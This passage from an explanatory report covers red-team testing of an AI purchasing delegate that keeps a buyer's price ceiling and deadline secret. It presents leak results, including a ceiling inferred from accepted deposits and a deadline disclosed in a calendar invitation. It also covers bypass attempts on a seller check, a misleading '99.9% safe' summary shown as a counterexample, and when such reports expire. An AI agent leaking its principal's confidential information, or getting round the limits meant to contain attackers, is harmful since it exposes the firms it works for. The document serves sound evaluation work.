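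| Leaks by secret | Ceiling 2 of 100, deadline 1 of 100 |
| All final sessions | 15% of 2,000 estimates were close enough |
| Checks on the attack | The search found 9 of 10 planted weaknesses. With every defence off, 171 of 200 scenarios leaked. |
| Judge accuracy | Software scores the estimates. A judge model also looks for hints, and flagged 110 of the 2,000 final sessions. In a random 400, it caught 18 of the 20 hints that people found and wrongly flagged 4 of the other 380 sessions. |
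| Task success | 184 of 200 deals closed (87–95%). On average, the firm kept 66% of the gap between its ceiling and the seller's minimum. |
| Failures found | Twice, the seller inferred the ceiling from the deposits that the delegate would accept. Once, the delegate put its deadline in a calendar invitation. |
| Attacks on the seller check | Testers tried to return under ten false company names, and failed each time |
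| Materials released | Code, instructions, scenarios, logs and hosted access to version 3.2. An independent institute holds the three working attacks and confirms the results. |
| Testers | An outside company, paid by the vendor |
| What would refute the claim | An outsider obtains the secret in at least 5 of the 200 scenarios, or fewer than 180 honest deals close, under these conditions |
| What would void the claim | Any change to the model, instructions, filters, memory or tools, or a way round the message limit or the seller check |
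| Expiry date | 1 June 2027 |

The ten repeats matter because a seller can guess right by luck. If the testers had run one session per scenario and counted every close estimate, about 28 of the 200 scenarios would have looked like leaks even if the delegate had revealed nothing. With the six-in-ten rule, luck alone should produce less than one apparent leak in the whole test.

The rule's drawback is that it excludes an attack that works four times in ten. The entry on all final sessions helps show whether such weaker leaks were common. Estimates were close 15% of the time, compared with 14% for guesses, and the three leaky scenarios could account for most of the difference, so weaker leaks can't have been common in this test.

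The entry on false company names is the least convincing. Ten failed attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, and a dealer who can return under new names can send far more than 40 messages. A firm with many large dealers among its suppliers should ask for a better test of that check before worrying about the three leaks.

The vendor could instead have summarised the same test like this:

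> In two million adversarial sessions, our delegate kept confidential information safe 99.9% of the time. Independent experts used state-of-the-art attacks.

This could be literally true if the delegate stated its secret outright in 2,000 of the two million practice sessions. That 0.1% rate includes all the early attempts that the attacker used only to learn what works, and leaves out every secret that the attacker inferred. The leak rate after practice was 3 in 200, or 1.5%, which is 15 times higher.

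The firm also couldn't use the short version to decide whether the test resembles its own negotiations. The short version gives no message limit, no description of what the attacker knew, and no measure of whether the delegate could still buy a machine. An outsider who extracted five ceilings wouldn't have refuted anything it claims. It gives no version or date, so nobody could tell when the result had stopped applying.

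### When does a report expire?

The vendor needs to respond differently to each of three events. An outsider's successful attack can refute the claim about version 3.2. A new filter doesn't refute the claim, but customers who receive the filter are no longer using version 3.2. If a dealer finds a way to open ten sessions, the claim about one session may still be true, but it no longer covers that dealer.

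| Event | What to re-run |
|---|---|
| New language model | The whole test, with a new attack search |
| New instructions or filter | A new search against the complete delegate, and the test with honest sellers |
| New tool or kind of attachment | The same, plus scenarios in which the secret could leave through the new tool |
| Longer memory | Attacks spread over several sessions |
| Newly published attack | That attack, adapted to the delegate, on the frozen version |
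| Much stronger attacking model | The search, with the same number of practice sessions |
| Way round the seller check | The final attacks, with as many sessions as a seller can now open |
| Different kind of purchase | New scenarios, with new ceilings and deadlines |

The vendor controls some of these events but has to watch for the others. In 2024, UK AISI listed new agent frameworks and new ways to bypass safeguards among the outside developments that matter for testing. NIST (2026) reported in June on a mathematical proof, based on the reasoning behind Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems instead of relying on one-off security measures. The proof is a reason to keep testing, but it doesn't establish how often the vendor should test.

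Rerunning old attacks is a quick first check after a change of model, but it is more informative when the new model is less robust than the old one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that had worked on more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round. If the vendor switches to a cheaper, less robust model, the three working attacks may well reveal a problem within an hour. If it switches to a more robust model and they fail, that is little evidence of what a new search would find.

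A vendor that revises its filters every week can't spend 200,000 euros re-running the practice sessions each time, but it could run the full search in 20 new scenarios for 20,000 euros. If the leak rate had jumped to 20%, this smaller test would find at least one leak 99% of the time, but if the rate had risen only to 5%, it would find none 36% of the time. Even if the test found no leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate would be 14%, far too high to support a claim of four leaks in 200.

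The vendor can therefore use the small test to detect a bad update, but not to renew the report. A firm with valuable secrets might prefer to stay on version 3.2 until the vendor has fully tested a later version. Staying is a poor choice if the update fixes a known leak. In that case, the vendor should tell customers that the new version is probably safer but has no current report.

A retest also needs new scenarios. ISED warns that published test sets can end up in the training data of later models. A vendor might also adjust its filters until the delegate stops leaking in the 200 published scenarios. The testers can generate new firms with the same program and keep some private. If version 4 leaks in two of the old scenarios but 15 of 200 new ones, the vendor has probably fixed the leaks in the published scenarios without fixing the weakness that caused them.

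The expiry date covers changes that nobody notices. A dealer who finds a new attack has good reason to keep quiet, and the language model's provider might change the model without telling the vendor. Six months is a judgement call, and a vendor whose customers face well-equipped dealers might choose three months.
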